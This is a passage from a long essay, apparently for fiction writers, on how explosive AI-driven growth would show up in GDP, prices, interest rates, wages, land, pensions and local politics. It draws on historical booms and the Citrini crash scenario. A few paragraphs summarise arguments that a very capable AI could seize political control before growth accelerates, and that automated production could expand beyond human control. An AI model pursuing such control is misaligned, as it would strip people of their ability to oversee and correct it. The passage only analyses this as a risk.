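Hardly any of this appears in GDP. Businesses use much of their AI to make other things, and GDP counts only the final product. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvements would have added four percentage points to American growth in 2025 if all of them had passed into final products. They call this an upper bound, and their quality measure relies on benchmark scores, which may have little to do with usefulness. They also think growth in AI capacity could abruptly start to show up in GDP, because AI's price may stop falling so fast once it competes directly with workers. In a story, GDP growth could therefore change little for several years and then jump, without any sudden change in the technology.

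### What GDP leaves out

Unpaid housework is the largest familiar omission from GDP. If Americans' unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare were included, they would have made up 16 percent of GDP and 30 percent of consumption in 2024, according to the BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*. If neighbours started paying each other to do all of this work, GDP would rise by about 19 percent, even though the same amount of housework would get done. A household robot that a family buys counts in GDP once, in the year of the sale, and the dinners it cooks afterwards don't count. If the family rents the robot, GDP includes the rent every month.

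GDP also misses benefits from free services. A free AI doctor might save lives while adding only some advertising revenue to GDP, and GDP could even fall if people stopped paying for appointments. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a supplementary measure that includes such benefits. They estimate the value of products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras from experiments in which people make choices with real consequences.

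Philip Trammell, one of the economists behind the survey of growth models, thinks that even if statisticians repaired all these omissions, as they could in principle, an invention could still make everyone better off while slowing GDP growth. His *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) describes an economy that produces only food, 5 percent more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. But as food becomes abundant, they spend more and more of their income on quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1.

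If the quartets later disappear, people have plenty of food and nothing else, just as they would if nobody had ever invented quartets. But GDP ends up lower than it would have been in that case, so the same final world can have two different GDP figures, depending on its history.

Anyone can now get unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books. Trammell argues that if AI keeps inventing things for people to want, spending could keep moving to whatever is still scarce, and GDP growth could stay moderate while the output of every older product exploded. He thinks full automation will probably happen, but gives only about even odds that growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth.

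The blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* takes the opposite view. It notes that computing power grew about 40 percent a year under Moore's law while American GDP grew 2 or 3 percent, but still predicts that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would show up in GDP. For the first decade or so, this seems more likely to me than Trammell's slow case. People spend a great deal on housing, transport and medicine and would buy much more of all three if they could. Producing more of them would raise GDP for some time before everyone had enough.

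### Counting machines or energy instead

Physical measures of growth do not require a choice of prices. A writer can say how many robots there are, or how much steel or electricity is produced, and readers can check these figures against the factories and fuel they would require. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how fast civilisation is using up the resources within its reach, but doubts that any single measure would serve every purpose.

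Physical measures can mislead too. Energy use can stay flat while medicine improves enormously, and a count of robots doesn't show whether anyone eats better. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines by themselves but making consumer goods still takes human labour. If machines can't easily replace that labour, they multiply rapidly while consumption grows only as fast as technology raises the workers' productivity. In a story set in that economy, the number of robots could double every year while people could buy only a little more than the year before.

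A little over four years before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Kokotajlo, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP should not be used to track AI at all. He was replying to people who measured the speed of an AI "takeoff" by whether world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one. He cared more about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thought it could easily come before growth accelerated. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and replacing established firms, whereas gaining political control might take only one very capable AI, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

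The historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. He also considers the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to seize control, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that an AI able to do 30 percent of human tasks might already be able to do the dangerous ones. This reply shows that an early loss of control is possible, but not that it is likely.

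In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee makes its fatal decision in 2027, before the boom. Kokotajlo's essay sketches a future in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without pausing at 30, so a story about life at 30 percent growth assumes a fairly gradual path.

### Guyana and Equatorial Guinea

A few places have grown at explosive rates, and Guyana is doing so now. It is a South American country of about a million people that started pumping offshore oil in late 2019. Its official growth rate was above 60 percent in 2022. Growth averaged 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world, according to the IMF's *Guyana* (2025). At that rate an economy more than triples in three years.

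Most of Guyana's growth came from oil. In 2024 oil output grew by nearly 58 percent and the rest of the economy by just over 13 percent, according to the IMF statement reprinted in News Room's *Guyana’s economic outlook favourable, Gov’t committed to prudent policies* (2025). In the first half of 2026 the whole economy grew 33.3 percent and the non-oil economy 10.1 percent, according to Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026). Most residents live and work in the non-oil economy, which is growing about as fast as China did in its fastest-growing decades.

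The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) gives Guyana's real GDP in 2012 prices, so an extra barrel of oil adds the same amount to GDP whatever the oil price is that year.

GDP includes all the oil produced in Guyana, whoever gets the money. Under the main contract, a group of companies led by ExxonMobil can take up to three quarters of the oil to cover its costs. It splits the rest equally with the government, which also receives a 2 percent royalty. *Guyana Explained* (Cruz, 2026) puts GDP at $27 billion a year now, or about $26,000 per person, but a large part of that is not Guyanese income.

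Residents have still gained. Unemployment has halved since 2021, according to *Guyana debt burden falls* (Silva Santos, 2026). *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says* (Ignite News, 2026) reports that wages are rising strongly enough for the IMF to recommend watching them closely, though it sees no clear overheating. The government has also given people cash.

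Electricity supply has been slower to grow. On the day Kaieteur News reported the 33.3 percent growth, it also ran a headline about the national power company, "GPL operating on razor-thin reserve". *Guyana Credits Private Investment for Growth as Turbines Run Short* (Williams, 2026) reports that the government wants new power plants, but a worldwide shortage of gas turbines is getting in the way. A story set in a boom could use this combination of record growth and a strained power supply.

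Equatorial Guinea, a small Central African country, grew even faster. An American company began pumping oil from a large offshore field there in 1996, and the economy grew about 150 percent in 1997, according to World Bank data. The country soon had one of the highest average incomes in Africa. Yet a 2006 survey found that about three quarters of its people lived below the national poverty line.

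Much of Equatorial Guinea's oil money went to the ruling family and its associates. In 2004 a US Senate investigation described accounts at Riggs Bank in Washington that had held up to $700 million and belonged to the government, its officials and their relatives. The capital gained new roads, ministries and guarded compounds for foreign oil workers, but many homes had no running water. Water supply, schools and clinics improved far more slowly than GDP. Some writers on AI now use the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that never reaches ordinary people's spending, and much of Equatorial Guinea's output fit that description. As oil production declined, the economy shrank in most years after 2012.

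### Shenzhen

Shenzhen is a better example of growth through factories, and its growth lasted much longer. It was a largely rural area of about 300,000 people on the border with Hong Kong when the Chinese government made it a special economic zone in 1980. Official figures give average growth of 20.7 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, which multiplies output about 1,500-fold. Before adjusting for inflation, the increase was 10,000-fold, from 270 million yuan to 2.7 trillion.

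Much of this growth came from a rising population. The 2020 census counted 17.6 million residents, more than fifty times as many as in 1980, so output per person grew by about 9 percent a year. That is still extraordinary over four decades, but if a resident's income kept pace with output per person, it would have doubled about every eight years, while the city's economy took less than four years to double.

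Factory owners and investors from Hong Kong did very well. So did many of the original villagers, who built apartment blocks on their land and lived on the rent. Migrants usually earned more than they could have on a farm, but they often worked long shifts and slept in dormitories. In the 1980s, builders added a floor to the International Trade Centre every three days, a pace that became famous as "Shenzhen speed".

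The rules on who could register as a local in Shenzhen changed much more slowly than its skyline. China ties many public services to a person's official place of registration, and in 2020 only about a third of the city's residents were registered there. Parents could assemble phones in Shenzhen for years and still have trouble getting a child into a state school. Housing also became extremely expensive compared with wages.

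### The United States, 1941–43

The American war economy was by far the largest of the four and grew the slowest. According to the BEA, it grew 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, so output rose by 64 percent over the three years.

Nearly all the extra output was for the war, which took about two fifths of GDP at its peak. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in 1943 as in 1941. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and the government rationed petrol, sugar, meat and tyres. But unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in 1940 to under 2 percent in 1943, and millions of people moved into better-paid work, including many women and Black Americans whom employers had turned away.

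Families therefore had good wages and not much to buy, and they saved about a quarter of their income after tax. There was far too little housing near the new plants, and some workers at Willow Run, Ford's bomber factory, lived in trailers and shacks. This wartime boom is probably the closest precedent for the early years of an industrial explosion, when machines and building materials go into more factories before consumers benefit much.

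Even these growth rates are uncertain, because bombers weren't sold in an ordinary market and the government controlled many other prices. The BEA uses wartime defence spending to show why statisticians shouldn't value old output at modern prices, since military equipment in the 2000s had completely different relative prices.

### A boom with no outside world

Each of these four booms depended on something that the whole world wouldn't have if it all grew at once. Guyana and Equatorial Guinea imported their technology and many of the engineers who ran it. Shenzhen drew workers from the rest of China and sold its products abroad. The United States had millions of unemployed people, existing factories to convert, and a government willing to buy almost any weapon that industry could make.

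An economy's size matters most for its effect on prices. Guyana produces about a four-thousandth of the world's output and, at 902,000 barrels a day, less than 1 percent of the world's oil, so it can double its oil production without noticeably lowering the oil price. If every country doubled its production of everything, there would be no outside buyers to take the surplus at the old prices, and some prices would collapse, as the price of machines does in the haircut example.

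Output of one commodity can also grow much faster than an economy that has to produce its own inputs. Guyana's oil companies ordered their production vessels from Asian shipyards, and each new vessel raised national output within months of arriving, so growth varies sharply from year to year. The IMF projected 16.2 percent growth for the whole of 2026, about half the rate of the first six months. Both figures could be right, because a vessel that started production in August 2025 added to output in the first half of 2026 but not in the first half of 2025. The world economy would have to build the shipyards as well, and no single vessel would change its growth rate much.

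The slow parts of these booms may be better guides than the growth rates. Electricity, housing, clean water and access to schools each lagged behind output in at least one of them, and none can be imported ready-made. Guyana can hope to get gas turbines sooner by outbidding another country. If the whole world tried to double its power supply at once, higher bids would change who got the first turbines, but the world as a whole would still have to wait for factories to make them.

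## Who buys, who owns and who decides: the social details stories leave out

Guyana can sell its oil abroad, but a world economy growing at 30 percent a year has to sell everything it makes to its own residents, firms and governments. One reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* wrote that people predict the economy will double every month, and asked who is buying a car every other day. Another reader doubted that people who had lost their jobs to robots could afford the products.

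### Whether people could want that much

The question about cars assumes that firms make things only because someone eventually wants them, that people's wants grow at a limited speed, and that people stay in charge of what firms make. If all three assumptions hold, output can't outgrow people's wants for long.

Wants have more room to grow than the example suggests. World output is about $14,000 per person a year, and a $30,000 car every other day would cost about $5.5 million a year. Even if everyone shared equally in growth of 30 percent a year and spent everything on cars, it would take nearly 23 years before they could afford that many. After ten years the average income would be about $193,000, and most people could find uses for that. They would also buy new kinds of things instead of more of the old ones. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by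 the early twenty-first century. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citadel Securities, 2026) points out that he was right about productivity, but people mostly chose to consume more instead of working less. Limited wants are therefore a weak objection to a ten-year boom, though a better one to a thirty-year boom.

Much of the output also doesn't need to reach consumers. GDP includes the machines that factories buy, because they count as investment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 80 of it. If output grows 30 percent a year and consumption only 3 percent, then after ten years output is 1,379 and consumption is 108. Owners would be putting 92 percent of output into more machines and buildings. That is physically possible, and in *AI 2027* most of the new factories make more factories. But the owners would need a reason to keep buying machines that never led to anything people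 want.

Wealthy people might keep saving because they like being rich. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) assumes that they enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and cites research finding that this describes the saving of the richest 1 percent of Americans well. Another motive is rivalry. Binder gives the example of two countries that start equal, one reinvesting everything it produces and the other reinvesting half. Within two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

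A commenter answered the question about cars by suggesting that output could go to arms races or to people who want to remake the world to suit their religion or ideology, since neither project has a natural limit. The reader objected that these are very particular futures and hardly what people mean by an economic boom. That seems fair, because a story that relies on an arms race to absorb output has to show a world filling up with weapons.

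Another reply in the same discussion described growth without human control. If settlers on an alien planet build automated factories, the factories can keep doubling whether or not the local animals want the products. If the animals have something useful, the settlers can trade with them, trick them or kill them. The logic is sound, but the reader had asked about a world where people stay in control.

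### The Citrini scenario

Whether people could afford to buy is a more serious problem than whether they would want to. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is about this problem. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah as a fictional memo dated June 2028 that looks back on two disastrous years. They call it a scenario, not a prediction.

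In the memo, AI agents learn to do most office work. Firms lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more staff. A typical firm's annual spending on employees falls from $100 million to $70 million, while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and many others like her push down pay for existing drivers. The top tenth of earners do more than half of American consumer spending, so their losses soon hurt everyone who sells to them. Citrini uses the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among ordinary people.

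The trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans that depended on customers renewing their subscriptions, and life insurers hold many of these loans. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 index of American shares is 38 percent below its peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year, and lenders are starting to worry about mortgages that were safe when they made them. Politicians argue over two plans to support displaced workers while the crisis gets worse.

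Even in the memo's good months, output grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate before adjusting for inflation, which is not explosive growth. But the memo covers debts, house prices, tax receipts and party politics, which stories about much faster growth often deal with in a single sentence.

Citrini published its story on Sunday, 22 February 2026, and the Dow fell 821 points the next day. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Linas, lists share price falls of 6.6 percent for DoorDash, 9 percent for the investment firm KKR and nearly 13 percent for IBM. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

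It is uncertain how much the memo contributed. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith (2026) attributes IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement that its AI could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Smith suspects that traders panicked about the companies Citrini named, since professional analysts must already have thought about AI. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened an audience that was already nervous.

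### Whether the spiral makes economic sense

Economists mostly attacked the idea of ghost GDP. Every sale is income for somebody, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asks where AI companies would get their revenue if hardly anyone could afford to buy things. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia similarly argues in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the income has to go somewhere.

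They are right about ghost GDP, and the memo doesn't use the term consistently anyway. Its real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row by the middle of 2027, so the output has disappeared from the accounts as well. But the accounting doesn't rule out a slump. Spending still equals output when both are low, because firms that can't sell their goods stop making them.

Fornaro and Wolf show how this could happen. Workers in their model spend all their wages, while owners save more of their income as they get richer. As a simplified example, suppose owners spend 40 percent of their profits, output is 100 and labour's share is 56 percent, its level before Citrini's crisis. People then consume 73.6 and firms invest the other 26.4. If labour's share falls to 46 percent, people consume only 67.6 of every 100. Output can stay at 100 if investment rises to 32.4, but if investment stays at 26.4, output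 drops to about 81.

So the outcome depends on investment and on what the government does. Fornaro and Wolf find that the same automation can produce a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The central bank would face inflation first, because automation lowers the real wage at which firms will employ everyone. Employers find it hard to cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. Later, consumer spending might be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high to keep everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies to help with both problems, and they don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

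Citadel Securities says a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little investment and unlimited growth in computing power. That is too strict, since Fornaro and Wolf get one with only a falling labour share and policymakers who don't react. Still, it's hard to believe that a government would do nothing for years while a tenth of workers were unemployed. Krugman's one exception is that demand could fall if the people who lost out were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but Citrini's story of mortgages and software loans is close to it, so the size of those debts matters a great deal.

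A milder version of Citrini's story has a historical precedent. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Such a pause suits a story about explosive growth better than Citrini's crash does, because an economy can't keep growing at 30 percent a year if its firms can't sell what they make.

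### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year, so borrowers have to offer them more. The Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives the interest rate at which people are content to save neither more nor less:

1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^θ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of consumption per person, and δ is impatience, or how much less people value next year's pleasures than this year's. The exponent θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. At ordinary growth rates the result is close to the textbook version, r = δ + θg.

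With δ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when consumption grows 2 percent a year and 31 percent when it grows 30 percent. If θ is 2, the rate at 30 percent growth is 61 percent. At 31 percent, a family that borrowed $300,000 for a house would owe $93,000 in interest in the first year. A neighbour who had borrowed at a low fixed rate before the boom would find her payments trivial within a few years, as long as her income kept up with everyone else's.

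Investors don't seem to expect explosive growth soon. At the end of March 2026 the US 30-year real interest rate was 2.75 percent. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

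The test works better against confident predictions of explosive growth than against claims that there is a small chance of it. Suppose growth of 30 percent a year starts ten years from now. Thirty years from now, people would be about 190 times richer than when the boom began, so $100 from a bond would mean almost nothing to them. But if investors thought this had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, they would pay about a tenth less for the bond today, which would raise its yield by only about a third of a percentage point. A rate of 2.75 percent could easily include that increase.

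Bond yields also move in a puzzling direction when AI improves. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

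By the Ramsey rule, this would mean that investors reacted to good news about AI by expecting slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The prospect of either extreme raises interest rates because it gives people little reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations and can't tell which is right. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

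Interest rates might even stay low throughout a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. This can happen when the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, and the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. Uncertainty also holds down the safe rate. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year from technology companies' spending plans, but the risks are so large that the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point.

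A writer can therefore justify cheap loans during a boom only if the gains are very unequal or the risks are frightening. In *AI 2040* the gains are much more equal, since everyone receives the Citizen's Dividend. With growth averaging 70 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of at least 72 percent. In Citrini's memo, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, which makes sense for an economy where people expect to consume less.

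### Prices

Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery early in a boom, and something similar is already happening with computer memory. AI companies' supply agreements and advance orders take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than the year before, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent.

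Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. New memory factories take years to build, and in the meantime a company that hopes to earn a fortune from a data centre will pay almost anything for memory, while someone buying a $150 phone won't. In a story, a poor family might first notice the boom when they can't replace a broken phone.

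Other prices could collapse at the same time. An hour of legal advice might cost a few cents while copper pipe doubled in price. Cowen thinks falling prices would spread the benefits of AI even to people who lost their jobs, and over many years he may be right. But cheap legal advice would help households little at first, because they spend much of their budgets on housing, food and energy, which depend heavily on land and materials.

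### Wages, land and ownership

Economists disagree about wages even when they agree about growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to human-level AI. Work that machines can't do becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, which is what happens to the electrician's work in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Tim Harford, in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025), calls this the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. People spend a growing share of their income on whatever is hard to produce more efficiently, such as nursing or restaurant meals.

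But once a machine can do the job, its cost limits the wage. Binder's $30,000 robot works almost all the time. If it lasts five years, its body costs about 80 cents an hour at an interest rate of 3 percent and about $1.75 at 31 percent, so the boom, by raising interest rates, makes robots more expensive to use. Computing and electricity add to this, but a person competing with the robot still couldn't earn anything like today's wages unless customers preferred a human.

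Workers' share of income can fall sharply without making them poorer. Suppose output grows 14-fold in ten years and labour's share drops from 60 percent to 6. Total wages still rise by about 40 percent. Workers would be better paid than ever but would reasonably feel left behind. In the Anthropic Institute's model, which stops in 2030, the share falls only to 45 percent. Most people in *AI 2027* live on a basic income, but the story mentions this too briefly to show how they feel about it.

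People whose incomes fell behind would feel it in the cost of land. Nobody can make more of central London, so if people keep spending the same fraction of their income on land, rents rise as fast as total income. A worker whose pay had risen 40 percent would be bidding for the same flat against people whose investments had grown 14-fold. Robots could help by building taller buildings and better railways, but only where planners and neighbours agreed. *AI 2027* covers the scarcity of land with its example of Manhattan penthouses. Cowen adds in his post that places with plenty of energy and data centres might become rich, and that people elsewhere might be too slow to move there.

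The price of land is much harder to predict than the rent. If rent grows at a rate g forever, a plot is worth next year's rent divided by r − g. With growth of 30 percent, that comes to about 77 times next year's rent if θ is 1, but only about two and a half times if θ is 2. Binder notes that economists' estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2, so the same boom could make homeowners very rich or wipe out most of their savings at the start, even while rents were climbing. Both figures are too extreme because no boom lasts forever, but a writer still shouldn't assume that house prices would rise.

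Who owns the machines matters more than anything else for how people live. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that grew with the economy would have $138,000 after ten years, while someone with no savings would have nothing. Governments could change this through taxes, public ownership or a dividend. Halperin is surprised at how little work economists have done on the best way to share the gains, and says it isn't clear what a universal basic income should look like. *AI 2040* makes sharing the gains part of its central agreement, whereas *Android Dreams* says far more than most stories about who manufactures the robots. In the Citrini memo, lobbyists immediately attack a proposal to give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure.

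### Taxes and pensions

Governments get much of their money from taxes on wages, so a boom's effect on their budgets depends on who earns the extra income. In the Citrini memo, federal tax receipts are 12 percent below official projections even though productivity is surging. The economists at The Two Cents expect a large surplus instead. They start from Congressional Budget Office projections in which slightly slower productivity growth costs the government $572 billion in revenue over ten years but reduces mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth should therefore raise revenue much more than spending.

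The two accounts can both be right, because the budget office assumes that growth reaches people in roughly the usual ways. If almost all of the growth went to companies, governments would need different taxes. A commenter on *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* argues that owners could avoid those taxes more easily than workers can avoid taxes on wages. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) points out that the free services GDP misses also bring in little tax, however much people value them.

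Harford suggests that even 7 percent growth would make most governments' debt problems disappear. This holds for debt already borrowed at low fixed rates. If a government owes as much as its economy produces in a year, pays 2.75 percent interest after inflation and borrows only to cover the interest, ten years of 30 percent growth reduce the debt to under 10 percent of output. But if it has to refinance everything at 31 percent from the start, the debt grows slightly faster than the economy. Governments with short-term debts would therefore gain much less from the boom.

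Readers could easily follow how pensions would fall behind wages. In the United States, a new retiree's Social Security pension depends on past wages, adjusted for the growth of average pay. After that it rises only with prices. Suppose a woman retires at the start of the boom with a pension worth 40 percent of the average wage, and average wages then grow 30 percent a year. Ten years later her pension still buys what it did before, but it is worth less than 3 percent of the average wage. Her younger brother, who retires that year, gets a far larger one. Congress could fix this with a single law, and pensioners vote in large numbers, so a story would have to explain why it hadn't.

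### What runs at human speed

Many things take as long as they do because people have to learn, argue or get used to something. The table shows how much the economy grows in that time.

| What people are waiting for | Time | Economy at 3% growth | Economy at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow court case | 3 years | 1.1 times as large | 2.2 times as large |
| The next presidential election | 4 years | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
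| A child to get through school | 12 years | 1.4 times | 23 times |
| A newborn to reach adulthood | 18 years | 1.7 times | 112 times |
| The last payment on a mortgage | 30 years | 2.4 times | 2,620 times |

School is perhaps the hardest of these to imagine. Parents choose a school partly by guessing what work will exist when their child leaves, and here they would have to guess about an economy 23 times the size. Many might stop guessing and choose whatever made the child happy, while others might push even harder for the few careers that still seemed safe.

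AI could shorten some of these delays. It could draft a court filing in seconds and check a building application overnight. But witnesses still need to testify, and neighbours need time to find out about a plan before they can object. Legislators can also remove steps. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* suspend the usual regulations, and governments have done similar things in wartime. These delays are therefore partly a choice, and a story can show who decides to remove them and who loses the right to object.

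Trust is harder to speed up by law. Harford imagines a robot masseur that only occasionally snaps someone's neck. A fault that shows up once in a million uses takes millions of uses to find, and after an accident people may want a long safety record before they try again. Habits also slow adoption. In February 2026, Citadel Securities found that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable" in an American survey, and argued that reorganising firms around a new technology is expensive and slow.

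Citrini answers that AI agents would get around people's habits by shopping, comparing prices and cancelling subscriptions for them. This is plausible for insurance renewals but much less so for surgery or childcare, where people want to know who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### Local consent

People already live near most of the sites that would be built on in an industrial explosion. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the data centres almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives the opponents' reasons, which include electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

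The votes make sense for the people who cast them, because the benefits of a data centre go to users and shareholders all over the world while the noise and new power lines stay in one town. Developers can offer the town money, move somewhere poorer or persuade a higher level of government to overrule it. Any of these would make a better scene than another rise in the Dow, because it happens to particular people in a particular place.

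A boom on the scale of Binder's would need many more foundries, machine shops and building sites than data centres. If output doubled every two or three years, a town that had narrowly agreed to one foundry would soon face a request for a second, and then for two more. Residents might agree more readily as the first foundry made them richer, or they might decide they had enough money and would rather keep the view.

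## Why readers find these worlds hard to believe

A reader might accept the town, the foundry and the quarrel about the view, and still not believe in an economy that doubles every two or three years. The reader may have any of three objections, which people often confuse. The world may be unfamiliar, so that the reader has trouble picturing it. It may seem improbable, so that the reader can picture it but doubts that anything like it will happen. Or it may contradict itself, because two things in the story can't both be true, such as output growing 14-fold while nobody produces more of anything.

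Only a contradiction is a fault in the story itself. A novel in which an asteroid hits Paris next Tuesday is very improbable, but it can be coherent. Complaints about improbability and complaints about contradiction therefore need different answers. Correcting the sums can remove a contradiction without making the story more likely to come true, and an economist who argues that 30 percent growth won't happen hasn't found a mistake in a story that assumes it.

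### Benjamin Jones's review

Most professional doubts are about probability. Davidson's 2021 report argued partly from history that another tenfold rise in world growth had some precedent, since growth had already risen from about 0.3 percent a year to 3 percent. Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report, including Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones whose simulations run to 2160). In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he called growth of 30 percent "very unlikely" but gave no probability.

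Jones objected that the tenfold ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If the rate was once 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference depends much less on the ancient rate, since growth rose by about 3 percentage points in either case. There is therefore a precedent for a rise of that size, but not for anything like a rise of nearly 30 points.

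Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One points out that growth has never risen by more than 0.3 points and says an economy doubling every 25 years would be crazy. That economist turns out to be wrong. Davidson meant the example only as a reply to anyone who dismisses 30 percent out of hand, and it is a good one. It gives little reason to expect 30 percent, since an economist who in 1900 predicted another tenfold rise would so far have been wrong.

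Jones also tried to convey how large the change would be. Average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. At 30 percent growth, people would be about 1,000 times richer in 25 years (nearer 700, without rounding the doubling time), so the economy would have to repeat all the gains of human history ten times. Jones's comparison exaggerates because growth multiplies. A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises and a thousandfold rise is three, so the economy would have to repeat those gains one and a half times. Davidson replied that much early progress went into feeding more people instead of raising incomes, and that ten years of 30 percent growth is roughly a century of recent progress.

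Jones accepted the point about population and said that a lot depended on how long the boom lasted. A century of 30 percent growth would make people 250 billion times richer, but "a limited period of 30% growth, like a decade" seemed more plausible. So a writer can answer part of this objection by limiting how long the boom lasts.

The next difficulty is replacing what already exists. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new equipment and new versions of things like airports. The owners of the old equipment and the people trained to use it would try to stop the change. Jones pointed out that most people live in countries that don't make full use of available technology, often because of how those countries are governed.

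Davidson suggested two routes that might need less rebuilding. The first was for everyone to live as the rich already do. Some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income was about $10,000. Closing that gap would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. Davidson said this route would avoid new infrastructure, but it's hard to see how, because people who spend $1 million a year have large houses and fly a lot. Jones replied that this was a theory of how poor countries catch up, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix corruption or insecure property rights. Davidson thought AI would at least supply skilled labour, and noted that skilled foreigners who move to poor countries earn nearly as much there as at home.

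The second route was expert services, such as medicine, law and teaching, which AI could provide over existing networks. Jones answered with the Baumol effect, using farming as an example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. This hardly affects GDP because corn is now so cheap, and farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson used a different value for the bottleneck setting and got a fourfold rise.

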